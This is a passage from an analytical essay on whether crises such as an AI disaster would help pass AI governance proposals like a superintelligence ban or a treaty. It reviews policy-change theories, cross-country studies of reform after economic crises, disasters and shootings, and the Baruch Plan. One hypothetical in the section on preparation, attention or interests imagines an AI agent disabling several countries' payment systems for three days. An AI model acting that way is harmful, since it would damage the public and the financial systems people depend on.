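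The score also misses what governments do before passing a law. Reuters reported that in June Washington made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although the MONITOR Act was not law. Nor does the score measure a proposal's aims. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that rates how strongly an AI policy emphasises each of five aims, such as national security or civil rights. The tool would easily distinguish the ban from a Manhattan Project, which the four steps don't, but it isn't meant to predict whether anyone will adopt either.

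Above all, the steps leave out veto points. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so any bill in the table that has not passed by early January 2027 falls back until someone reintroduces it. By Lau and colleagues' count, the Democrats then take over with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if every Democrat backed the ban, it would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

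## Theories of how a crisis changes what can pass

Counting votes takes everyone's present position as given. For the Sanders-Casar ban or MIRI's treaty to pass, something would have to change what the people at the veto points want, what they will say in public, or how much time they spend on the subject. Political scientists and economists have several theories of how a crisis could do this. Most are decades older than the AI debate, and they imply different strategies for someone who already has a draft treaty.

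### The policy window

The best-known theory comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington and published his account in 1984. He borrowed from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems and solutions build up separately and are paired more or less by chance. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the model's inventors, who wrote in 1972 that organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

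Kingdon's version has three parallel streams. The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government draft and debate proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem suddenly becomes pressing or when politics shifts, for example after an election. A policy entrepreneur, who has put time and reputation into a proposal, then has a short time to persuade officials that it addresses the problem before the window closes.

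Specialists draft solutions before anyone needs them, so what passes in a crisis is usually older than the crisis and may fit it badly. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon writes that people promote solutions out of self-interest, such as keeping a job or expanding their unit, and not because a problem calls for them. After a serious AI accident, MIRI's treaty and the Manhattan Project for AI would both be available, and the advocates of each would say the accident had proved them right. If the accident involved a Chinese model, advocates of the Manhattan Project would probably find it easier to make their case.

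Kingdon's model predicts that even a terrible crisis changes little if nobody has a workable proposal ready or if opponents hold the veto points. A major institution that officials invented from scratch during an emergency would count against the model, but few researchers test it this way. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 English-language articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, but they also cite an earlier review which found that researchers used Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they meant. Without agreed definitions, a researcher can decide that a policy window was open because a law passed, and the window then can't explain why the law passed.

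Kingdon was explaining how subjects get onto the agenda, and other scholars later extended his theory to cover adoption. For AI, adoption is much harder. One willing committee chair can hold a hearing on superintelligence, while a treaty with China needs the approval of both the US Senate and the Chinese government.

### What a disaster does to attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for disasters, symbols that catch on, and officials' personal experiences. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, limited the term to disasters that are rare and strike a particular community. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 would not meet his definition because it was not a disaster, even though a burst of policymaking followed.

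The sequence after such an event is fairly regular. People who had ignored the subject learn about it from the news. Advocates then describe the event as a failure of existing policy and claim that their proposal would have prevented it or reduced the harm. Opponents try to delay action until the alarm fades and people start asking what the proposal would cost. Birkland has generally looked for effects within two years. If attention to an AI disaster lasted about that long, most of the SAFE AI Act would come into force just as public attention faded, because of the act's 18-month delay.

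In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his earlier theory "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete. He now holds that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not create new policy by itself and may change nothing. The Exxon Valdez spill fits this description because it ended an old dispute. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the spill. No comparable dispute about an AI treaty has come close to a decision.

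A sceptic could object that the theory cannot be used to forecast, because, as Birkland concedes, observers learn how focal an event was only by watching what follows. People can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. Birkland notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident revived arguments about nuclear power in the United States and Europe, and that different countries drew different conclusions. A bigger disaster does not necessarily focus attention better. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* takes as its main case COVID-19, a huge focusing event accompanied by floods of information, misinformation and political polarisation, and connects these to a numbing of the stories that advocates depend on. An AI disaster would probably come with at least as much false information, some of it produced by AI.

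### Long stability and sudden bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why attention matters. They took the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology, where it describes species that hardly change for long periods and then change quickly. In their account, a small circle of officials, companies and experts usually controls a subject. The circle keeps control by giving the subject a reassuring image, often a technical or boring one, and by answering complaints with small adjustments. This negative feedback can keep a policy stable for decades.

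Then somebody gets a different image accepted. Courts, other committees and state governments get involved, and the attention each one attracts brings in more participants. This positive feedback can end the circle's control in a few years. Baumgartner and Jones's classic case is American nuclear power, whose public image went from cheap, clean energy to danger. Utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the burst of change began without a disaster.

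Presidents and party leaders deal with only a few subjects at a time, while specialists in different fields can work on hundreds in parallel. Decisions also have to get through what Baumgartner and Jones call institutional friction, meaning everything that makes it hard to turn a demand into a decision, including veto points. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) ranks sets of policy data by the amount of friction in each process and concludes that friction accounts for most of the pattern in what governments produce. Friction blocks small changes while pressure builds, and when the pressure gets through, the change is large.

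Punctuated equilibrium can be tested against budget data. If policy moved in proportion to events, the sizes of annual budget changes would roughly follow a bell curve. The theory predicts more tiny and enormous changes than a bell curve would, and fewer moderate ones. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in American federal budgets. The theory is much less useful for predicting when a burst of change will come, or in which direction.

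An AI treaty faces about as much friction as any policy can, so the theory predicts no change for a long time and then possibly a large one. Repeated failure therefore doesn't mean that campaigners are getting nowhere, though it is also what they would see if the treaty were never going to happen.

### Support that people hide

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and earlier work on the fall of communism in eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran studied people who conceal their opinions, which the theories above treat as visible. He calls this concealment preference falsification. Someone who privately wants change stays quiet as long as the penalty for speaking out is high, and the penalty falls as more people speak out. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be in open opposition before they join.

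Kuran imagines a society of ten people. One has a threshold of zero and protests regardless of what others do. Two will join once 20 percent are protesting, and the other thresholds are 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The lone protester makes up 10 percent, which is too few to bring in anybody else, so the society looks content. If one of the two people at 20 percent has a bad experience and her threshold drops to 10, she joins and brings the total to 20 percent. The other person at 20 then joins, which makes 30, and the protest keeps growing until it includes nine of the ten, even though nobody else's views have changed.

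A crisis can be the bad experience that pushes someone to speak out, or it can make an unpopular opinion safe to express. If Kuran is right, open support for a radical measure can rise sharply within days, and experts will not predict it because people had hidden their views. The theory would fail in a given case if anonymous surveys taken before the crisis showed no more support than people expressed openly. In AI, it would apply to legislators and laboratory employees who privately favour strict limits. A few employees have already backed the Sanders-Casar ban in the press. On Kuran's account, their number matters less than whether any colleagues would join them if slightly more people spoke out.

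Kuran's politicians falsify their preferences, which means they know what they want but misreport it. The politicians in the study by Walgrave and his colleagues were instead mistaken about what voters think. A published poll corrects that mistake, but it doesn't protect a senator from her donors if she states her real preferences.

A crisis can also lead people to conceal their opposition to a proposal. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and it seems unlikely that only one senator had serious doubts. A proposal that passes because opponents are afraid to object may lose its majority once they feel able to do so.

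### Why a majority can refuse a reform that would help it

Even when everyone is honest and fully attentive, voters may reject a reform that would benefit most of them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) uses the example of trade policy to show that this can happen simply because people do not know which of them will gain, even if voters are rational and not averse to risk, and no powerful lobby is involved.

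Take 100 voters. Forty are sure to gain 1 from a reform. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of the 60 knows which group he or she is in. Each works out the average:

(20 × 1 + 40 × (−1)) / 60 = −1/3

Each of the 60 expects to lose a third of a point and votes no, so the reform fails 60 to 40. Yet it would have made 60 people better off, the 40 certain winners and 20 of those who voted no. The voters could know all of these totals and still vote the same way.

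The winners would gain 60 points in total and the losers would lose 40, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and still keep 20. But a promise of compensation may not persuade the losers, because they can foresee that the winners will be a majority once the reform is in place and could vote to end the compensation.

Fernandez and Rodrik's model contains no crisis, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a crisis makes the status quo worse by 0.5 for everybody, and that the reform would put an end to this loss. An uncertain voter now compares the reform with a worse alternative:

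−1/3 + 1/2 = 1/6

Each of the 60 now expects to gain a sixth of a point, and the reform passes unanimously. It would also survive the end of the crisis, because by then 60 people, a majority, know that they have gained. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the crisis hypothesis, since the crisis has to change the result of only one vote. Fernandez and Rodrik find a similar pattern in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's firmest defender.

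The calculation depends on the crisis hurting only those who keep the status quo. If everybody loses 0.5 whether or not they adopt the reform, the losses cancel out and the 60 still vote no. This is the case in the AI race model described earlier, where disasters harm both racers equally.

The same crisis also lets bad reforms through. A reform might give 30 voters a gain of 1 point each and 70 voters a loss of 1, with nobody knowing in advance which group they are in. In normal times each voter expects to lose 0.4, so the reform gets no votes. If the crisis leaves each voter 0.5 worse off, and they expect the reform to end it, each expects to gain 0.1 from the reform, and all 100 vote for it. With gains and losses of this size, voters in such a crisis will pass any reform that would benefit more than a quarter of those who are uncertain. The 70 losers end up half a point worse off than if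 they had endured the crisis. If the crisis was going to end soon anyway, or if the reform does nothing to end it, they lose a whole point and get nothing in return.

Voters who pass a bad reform can repeal it at the next opportunity, because they have found out who lost. Fernandez and Rodrik stress that voters who reject a good reform keep rejecting it, because they never learn how they would have fared under it. This favours the status quo in ordinary times, and it is a reason to try reforms, but only if voters will get a second vote. A permanent ban or a treaty that is hard to leave weakens the protection that repeal offers, and people are most likely to agree to one during a crisis, when bad proposals are also easiest to pass.

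Sunset clauses, which end a law automatically unless legislators renew it, might help, but Fernandez and Rodrik's longer model suggests that they can also reduce support for a reform. Workers in the model must pay for retraining before they can benefit from a reform. Some will not pay if they expect the reform to be temporary, so they vote against a short reform that they would have accepted if it were permanent. An AI company would likewise have little reason to build a large testing department under a law due to lapse in two years.

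### What remains when the crisis is over

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs examines how long crisis measures last, a question Friedman and Kingdon say little about. He argues that American government grew in the twentieth century partly through a ratchet effect. Its powers expand suddenly in a war or depression, level off, and shrink when the emergency ends, but never return to their earlier trend. CNN Money (1987) gives two examples from the Second World War. Income tax withholding from wages became permanent, and rent control ended in most cities but survived in New York and some others.

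Higgs argues that government expands in a crisis because frightened citizens want quick action and officials prefer methods that hide the cost. Drafting a million soldiers at low pay, for example, adds much less to the tax bill than hiring them would. Government does not fully shrink back afterwards because new agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, and because people's beliefs change. Opponents had warned that controls on prices and materials would lead to tyranny, but their warnings became less convincing when newspapers kept printing and elections took place on time. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, stresses that in Higgs's theory a crisis alone does not bring permanent growth, because the prevailing ideology can restrain government as well as encourage it.

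Refuting the ratchet would require showing that government power eventually fell back to its old trend. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs describes officials who went home after the war with contacts and beliefs that shaped American foreign policy for decades, and remarks that no econometrician could find this legacy in a statistical series. He may well be right about those officials, but if the most important effects cannot show up in the data, then data showing a full return to trend would not count against the ratchet.

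Higgs disliked the mechanism he described, but people who want AI institutions might welcome it, because it would supply the constituency that measures passed in a crisis lack at first. Antonio Ciccone reaches a similar result within Fernandez and Rodrik's trade model, in a comment also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004). A reform draws people into the activities that profit from it, and they then vote to keep it, even though some of them would have rejected it had they known from the start how it would affect them.

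This works better for some AI governance designs than for others. A licensing agency would create inspectors, testing firms and licensed companies that had already paid to comply, all with something to lose from repeal. A ban on superintelligence would employ far fewer people. It would benefit everyone it kept from harm, but people seldom organise to defend a law because it prevented a disaster.

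Political scientists who study critical junctures also care about lasting effects, but put more weight on individual decisions. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a fairly short period in which powerful people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect an outcome. Ordinary economic and institutional constraints loosen, leaders pick from a wider range of options, and their choice sets the institution on a path that is hard to leave. The period has to be brief compared with its legacy, so a decade can be a critical juncture if its effects last a century, but not if they last a year.

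Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a critical juncture can end without change. If leaders seriously considered a new institution but then restored the old one, the episode still counts as a critical juncture, and a researcher who leaves out such cases will overestimate the power of crises. They also warn against treating a whole country as being at a critical juncture, because an upheaval may make one institution easier to change without affecting another. An AI accident could make domestic licensing politically possible without improving the prospects for arms control between the United States and China.

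Most importantly, Capoccia and Kelemen think that a few people usually decide the outcome. They point out that Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794 and that Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard across much of Europe. Economists often explain the side of the road on which a country drives as the result of many small chance events among drivers instead. If AI governance works the way Capoccia and Kelemen describe, it matters a great deal who holds office when the crisis arrives. A president who encourages superintelligence, as Trump does, would probably choose differently from one who fears it.

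The theory predicts that similar countries in similar crises will diverge because their leaders chose differently. It fails where conditions from before the crisis already explain the result. Researchers can check this by reconstructing which options leaders had and why they rejected some of them, but this requires good archives and some honesty about how hindsight affects the researchers' judgment. *Critical junctures* (Capoccia, 2016) also lists things to look for, including new coalitions that form to support a reform.

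### Change without a crisis

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen reject the assumption that most of these theories share, that institutions stay much the same until something shakes them. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) they describe four ways in which institutions change gradually:

- **Displacement** replaces old rules with new ones.
- **Layering** adds new rules on top of the old.
- **Drift** leaves a rule as it is while the world changes around it, so that its effect changes.
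- **Conversion** puts an existing rule to a new use.

How a rule changes depends on how easily opponents can block reform and how much room the text leaves for interpretation. Where opponents can block repeal and the text is strict, reformers tend to add new rules on top of the old one (layering). Where opponents can block repeal but enforcement is loose, the rule stays in place while its effect changes (drift). Where opponents have little power to block reform, reformers can replace the rule (displacement) or, if the text is vague, use it for a new purpose (conversion).

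AI policy already has examples of drift and layering. The EU's computing threshold for models with "systemic risk" will drift as algorithms improve, unless the European Commission changes the number. American rules for the government's own use of AI show layering and its partial reversal. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces how the federal government told agencies in 2020 to list their AI systems, added duties in 2024 to notify people and let them opt out, and dropped both of those duties in 2025. The listing requirement remained through every revision. The paper also reports that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. These changes did not require a catastrophe, though they all fall well short of bans.

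An institution with real power that appeared straight after a shock, with no earlier versions to build on, would be evidence against Mahoney and Thelen's theory of gradual change. Cases where pressure grows for years and a crisis comes just before the change are harder to judge. Capoccia and Kelemen exclude these from their theory and call them tipping points, in which a cause accumulates and makes the result more likely until it crosses a threshold. To test the crisis hypothesis in such cases, a researcher has to estimate how much longer the reform would have taken without the crisis. If it would have taken another year or two, gradual change was the main cause and the crisis determined when the reform happened.

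### Preparation, attention or interests?

If an AI agent disabled the payment systems of several countries for three days, Kingdon would expect the outcome to depend on who had a workable bill ready and knew the right officials. Baumgartner and Jones would expect it to depend on whether national leaders kept handling the issue themselves or handed it back to the usual specialists after a month. Fernandez and Rodrik's reasoning suggests that even a well-drafted treaty and a year of front-page coverage would achieve very little unless the failure had changed what companies, voters and governments stood to gain from agreeing.

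Evidence from Lebanon favours the last view. Mahmalat (2020), in *Fractionalization, Crises, and Reform*, describes how parliament passed a controversial anti-money-laundering law in November 2015, during fiscal hardship and political paralysis. The same politicians, with the same balance of power, failed to pass a budget. The anti-money-laundering law brought banks into line with American regulations and sanctions that threatened the whole financial sector, while the budget divided the factions over who would bear the costs. Two cases from one country are limited evidence, but the difference between them is hard to explain by a general sense of emergency alone.

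The answer may also differ between AI proposals. The three bills competing in Congress already share an outline, so a prepared text and a few weeks of congressional leaders' time could be enough to pass one. The superintelligence treaty has much worse prospects, because the US and Chinese governments each still expect to gain from winning the race. A disaster that didn't change that expectation would draw plenty of attention to the treaty but win it very few new votes.

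## Statistical studies of reform after crises

If crises draw attention to reform but add few votes for it, countries that suffer them should debate reform more than other countries but not pass much more of it. Economists and political scientists have tested such predictions by comparing many crises, including those that led to no reform. None of these studies is about AI. Most are about economic crises, because inflation and debt are easy to measure and because the crisis hypothesis is widely accepted among economists.

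### Economic crises

*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Drazen and Easterly, 2001) was an early test, with data on up to 169 countries. It sorted countries by inflation, looked at them again five years later, and treated improvement as a sign that the government had reformed, rather than measuring reform directly. Countries with extremely high inflation went on to have lower inflation than countries where it had been moderately high. The same held for the black-market premium, the extra that people pay for foreign currency outside official channels. But the effect appeared only above about 1,000 percent, a level that most countries never reach. The paper found nothing similar for budget deficits, current account deficits or falling output.

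Extreme values tend to be followed by milder ones, so inflation in the worst cases would have fallen somewhat anyway. But that alone would only have brought those countries closer to the rest, and they ended up with lower inflation than the moderate cases. Foreign aid may be part of the reason, because donors cut it when inflation became extreme, which left governments with fewer ways to put off reform.

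Pitlik and Wirth found a related pattern in 123 countries between 1970 and 1999. Governments liberalised their economies most in the deepest slumps, less in calm periods, and least in middling slumps. This suggests that a warning shot may not be enough to prompt reform, although recessions differ from AI accidents in so many ways that the comparison is loose.

Political crises seem to influence reform more than economic ones do. In *Crises, What Crises?*, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010) compared the two in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. Their economic measures included the worst one-year fall in output and the number of years of currency crisis, and their political measures included revolutions and assassinations. They studied trade and labour-market liberalisation because these are harder than the reforms others had tested, as two of them explain in Credit Writedowns' *Do economic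 crises lead to policy reform?* Political crises had the stronger influence, tending to bring freer trade but often less labour-market reform.

Aaron Tornell had reached a similar conclusion in 1998 with data on 108 countries. The chance of trade reform was 27 percent after an economic crisis alone and 60 percent when drastic political change came with it. An obvious explanation is that upheaval removes the people who could block reform. An ordinary election removes far fewer of them than a revolution does, so the new Congress that takes office in January 2027 is unlikely to have an effect that large.

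The most careful work on financial crises is by Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*. They matched 306 banking, inflation and debt crises in 70 countries with indices of how far governments had liberalised seven parts of the economy between 1973 and 2006. Each index runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score mostly means less state control. Their main equation is

Y(i,t) = α + β × PostCrisis(i,t) + ρ(i) + γ(t) + ε(i,t)

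Y is one of the indices for country i in year t. PostCrisis equals 1 in the year a crisis starts and the four years after it, and 0 otherwise. ρ controls for whatever is constant about a country, γ controls for whatever affects all countries in the same year, α is a constant and ε is the error. β is then the difference between how far the index moved in countries after a crisis and how far it moved elsewhere. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

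In democracies, none of the seven estimates of β differed significantly from zero. The estimates are fairly precise, with 95 percent confidence intervals that rule out an average gain of more than about 0.04 on any index. In autocracies, four indices fell significantly, including openness to foreign capital, which fell by 0.080, and the banking index, which fell by 0.077. The fall in openness to foreign capital shrank to 0.021 when Gokmen and colleagues controlled for how liberal each country had been before the crisis, so much of it may have occurred because some countries had more liberalisation to reverse.

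They argue that crises made autocrats afraid of losing power, so the autocrats protected the business interests that kept them there. Anti-government demonstrations rose by about 70 percent after a crisis, and the yearly chance of a transition to democracy doubled, from roughly 2 percent to 4 percent. More speculatively, they suggest that in democracies, pressure from the International Monetary Fund to liberalise may have cancelled out domestic pressure to stop.

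Gokmen and colleagues also give a reason why a crisis could turn voters against reform. People with savings can get through the costly early stage of a reform in normal times, but not when a crisis has used up their savings. In the earlier example of 100 voters, a reform passed because a crisis made the status quo worse by 0.5. If the crisis also doubles what the losers stand to lose, each uncertain voter expects

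(20 × 1 + 40 × (−2)) / 60 + 1/2 = −1/2

and the reform fails again. An AI accident might do this if it left companies more dependent on the newest models, for example to fix the security holes that attackers had used.

These results are in one respect less discouraging for AI governance than they sound, because "reform" in most of these studies means less government control, while nearly all the AI proposals would add some. Vincenzo Galasso's study of 25 rich countries from 1975 to 2008 found that economic crises coincided with fewer privatisations but more financial regulation, and that right-wing parties, which usually liberalise finance, regulated it during crises. This fits Higgs's fear that crises expand government better than Friedman's hope that they would lead to free-market reforms. In a crisis, it may therefore be easier to create a regulator of AI companies than a free-trade agreement.

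### Disasters and shootings

Natural disasters are more like the events AI campaigners have in mind, and delayed reform cannot cause an earthquake. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries that reported their progress under a UN framework for reducing disaster risk. Governments graded themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. The researchers compared the change in these grades between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of disasters in the first period, and with the deaths, economic losses and people affected, all relative to each country's long-run average. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative.

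Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their averages, Japan's partly from the 2011 tsunami. Chile's grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain of any country, and Japan's did not change. Self-grading is a crude measure. Japan may also have had little room to improve, although Nohrstedt and colleagues found no sign that starting grades explained the overall result. Grades rose in 63 of the 85 countries. If they are roughly right, most governments were improving their policies anyway, which fits Mahoney and Thelen's account of gradual change better than the crisis hypothesis.

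American mass shootings allow a better test because they are sudden, hard to predict and spread across 50 states with separate legislatures. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from 1990 to 2014. They compared legislative activity before and after shootings, both in the states where the shootings happened and in other states. A shooting increased the number of gun bills in the following year by about 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. They roughly estimate that each death in a mass shooting led to as many bills as 125 ordinary gun murders. Attention seems to be the reason, since an extra hour of gun coverage on the network evening news was associated with 13 percent more bills.

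Fewer than one gun bill in six became law, and the outcome depended on which party was in power. In Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115 percent after a shooting. Florida, for example, allowed teachers to carry guns in schools after the massacre at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect in Democratic legislatures, and generally none on laws tightening restrictions. However, both parties passed more such tightening laws after shootings that killed ten or more people. Only 11 cases support this exception, but it resembles Drazen and Easterly's finding that only extreme inflation made a difference.

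These results on the direction of change are based on only 37 percent of the laws. The researchers hired people to read summaries and say whether each law loosened or tightened restrictions, and two readers of the same summary agreed only 52 percent of the time. The researchers dropped the laws that readers disagreed about and those that were neutral or unclear.

*Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) used votes on gun bills between 2011 and 2022 to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive, then checked whether legislators moved along it after a mass shooting in or near their own district. Across 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators, the average movement was close to zero, and the data rule out anything larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. A Republican in California told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had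 warned that each tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the legislator's seat. The researchers could not confirm this.

The two gun studies suggest that a shooting gives the majority party an opportunity to pass laws it already wanted but changes few legislators' minds. If AI worked the same way, campaigners would gain more from winning over the majority before an accident than from making good arguments afterwards. But parties have not yet taken fixed sides on AI as they have on guns. Republicans have sponsored or co-written several of the bills that would regulate AI companies, and the right-wing parties in Galasso's study regulated banks when they had to. An AI accident could therefore still change votes, at least until opposing regulation becomes a test of party loyalty.

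### What counts as a crisis, and what counts as reform

The economic studies contradict one another partly because they define crises differently. Abiad and Mody counted inflation above 50 percent a year as a crisis and found no effect on financial reform. Agnello and his co-authors set the threshold at 20 percent, used the same reform data, and found that inflation crises did lead to reform. Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, object most to such fixed thresholds, because politics is driven by whether people see their situation as a crisis. Most Germans would see 20 percent inflation as a crisis, while many Argentines would have welcomed it in recent years.

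Perceptions of crisis are hard to measure fairly. Politicians talk about a crisis most when they already want to act, so a researcher who relies on speeches or headlines is almost guaranteed to find that crises precede reform, whether or not they cause it. Opinion surveys taken before anyone proposes a reform would be a safer measure.

Even apparently objective data can have this problem. Gokmen and colleagues took their crisis dates from Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who count as a banking crisis the closure, merger or takeover of banks, or large-scale government aid to an important one. So some of the 107 banking crises are in the sample because a government intervened. A study of AI accidents would have the same problem if it counted only those that led to emergency hearings.

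Reforms are also hard to count. Tornell recorded a trade reform either when a country removed trade barriers or when trade rose by more than 7 percent relative to national income. He recorded an economic crisis when income per person, measured in dollars, fell by more than 18 percent. A sharp devaluation could meet both definitions without any change in trade law, because it shrinks national income in dollars while exports keep much of their dollar value. Counts of bills and laws have a different weakness, which is that they give a law setting up a study committee the same weight as a ban on assault weapons.

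Gokmen and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with only large jumps in the indices. After crises, large moves towards liberalisation became less likely and large reversals more likely. This makes it harder to argue that their averages hide a burst of radical liberalisation. However, an index still can't distinguish an unconventional new institution from a large change in a familiar policy.

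Reform can also come before a crisis. Careless financial liberalisation can cause a banking crisis, and governments may reform early because they see trouble coming. A standard check is to add the years before each crisis to the equation, to see whether countries were already changing policy. Gokmen and colleagues found little sign of this, except in agriculture and, to some extent, capital controls. In studies of AI, reporting rules would create a similar problem. A law that required companies to disclose accidents would increase the number on record, and a careless researcher might conclude that the law had followed a wave of accidents.

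The selection of cases better explains why the crisis hypothesis seems so obvious. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviews 86 studies from twenty years of research, covering 121 cases. About 85 percent reported some change in policy. But the review included only studies that discussed a link between crisis and change. Scholars also seldom write about a crisis after which nothing happened, so the figure cannot be read as the chance that a crisis brings reform. Only 35.5 percent of the cases came with a definition of crisis.

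Crises are also much more common than the word suggests. In the data that Gokmen and colleagues used, 56 percent of the observations fall in the five years from the start of a crisis, partly because the sample leaves out countries that never had one. If governments in that sample had reformed at random, more than half of their reforms would still have come after a crisis. An older study of public enterprises in 24 developing countries found that a downturn came before reform in 80 percent of cases. That figure means little until someone works out how often downturns also occurred when no reform followed.

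### From policy change to new institutions

Hardly any of these studies measure whether institutions were founded. The telephone and electricity index that Gokmen and colleagues used comes fairly close, because it partly depends on whether an independent authority issues licences. On average, it did not rise significantly after crises in either democracies or autocracies. In the disaster study, grades for institutions and national priorities rose by 0.15, the smallest gain of the five areas, compared with 0.25 for knowledge and education. This small gap fits the common experience that governments find it easier to run training courses than to set up agencies.

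Hallerberg and Scartascini found more encouraging evidence in 17 Latin American countries between 1990 and 2005. Debt crises made governments more likely to adopt lasting budget rules, such as legal limits on deficits, while banking crises made them less likely to do so. A budget rule helps address a debt crisis, but a government in the middle of a banking crisis needs money quickly and has little use for new limits on borrowing. By the same reasoning, an accident during testing of a new AI model would help a proposal for government inspectors more than an AI-driven stock market crash would.

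Radical institutions are also so rare that a study could miss even a large effect of crises. Suppose the chance of founding one is 1 percent in an ordinary five-year period, and a crisis doubles it. Across 306 crises, researchers would expect about six such institutions, compared with three if crises made no difference. But six or more would occur by chance about one time in eleven, so researchers could not be confident that crises had any effect, even though a doubled chance would matter a great deal to people campaigning for a treaty.

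The standard method also misses common responses to shocks that affect everyone. Luca and colleagues point out that they cannot detect a national response to a shooting, because the yearly average absorbs any change that happens in every state at once. The year term in the equation for financial crises does the same. A serious AI accident would probably alarm most governments in the same week, leaving no unaffected group to compare them with, and β would not capture a treaty that they all signed in response.

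## Nuclear cases, from the Baruch Plan to Fukushima

When a shock hits every country at once and statistics are little help, historians can still find out who wanted a treaty, who could have refused it, and how much of it had already been drafted. Nuclear technology offers useful cases because governments faced five major nuclear shocks between 1945 and 2011 and responded to them very differently. The boldest proposal, which failed, followed the first shock, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

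### International ownership of the atom

Three months after the bombings, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on the subject, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946. The American government then needed a proposal, and a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the job of drafting one to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, was their chairman, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the thinking. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical firms.

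*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed giving all dangerous nuclear work to an international Atomic Development Authority. The consultants recall that they had expected only to list the options, but after seven weeks they all backed this plan. They assumed that inspection alone would fail, because much the same mines and plants can serve a power station or a bomb, and inspectors checking national programmes would have to guess at intentions. Under the plan, inspectors would not need to guess, because anyone but the Authority who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

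According to Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority's first task would be to own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would also refine the material, run the plants that turned it into bomb fuel, and study explosives itself so that its staff could recognise a secret programme. Countries could keep safer activities, such as medical research, under licence. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed. Planners of a joint AI project face the same problem when choosing where to put data centres.

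President Truman picked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch made the plan friendlier to business by returning most mining and refining to private firms, under the Authority's inspection, and tougher by adding punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June 1946, named five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and obstructing its staff. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto the penalty. He wanted to prevent delay because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

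### Why Washington could propose it

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the fullest study of the Baruch Plan with AI in mind. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that the plan went far beyond anything else diplomats took seriously in the 1940s. The UN Charter, less than a year old, contained nothing so intrusive, and nobody proposed such controls for any other weapon.

They give four reasons why the Baruch Plan was taken seriously. Many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. After living through a terrible war, many also thought that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already founding new international bodies, such as the UN. And the scientists who had built the bomb, who were suddenly famous, campaigned for international control.

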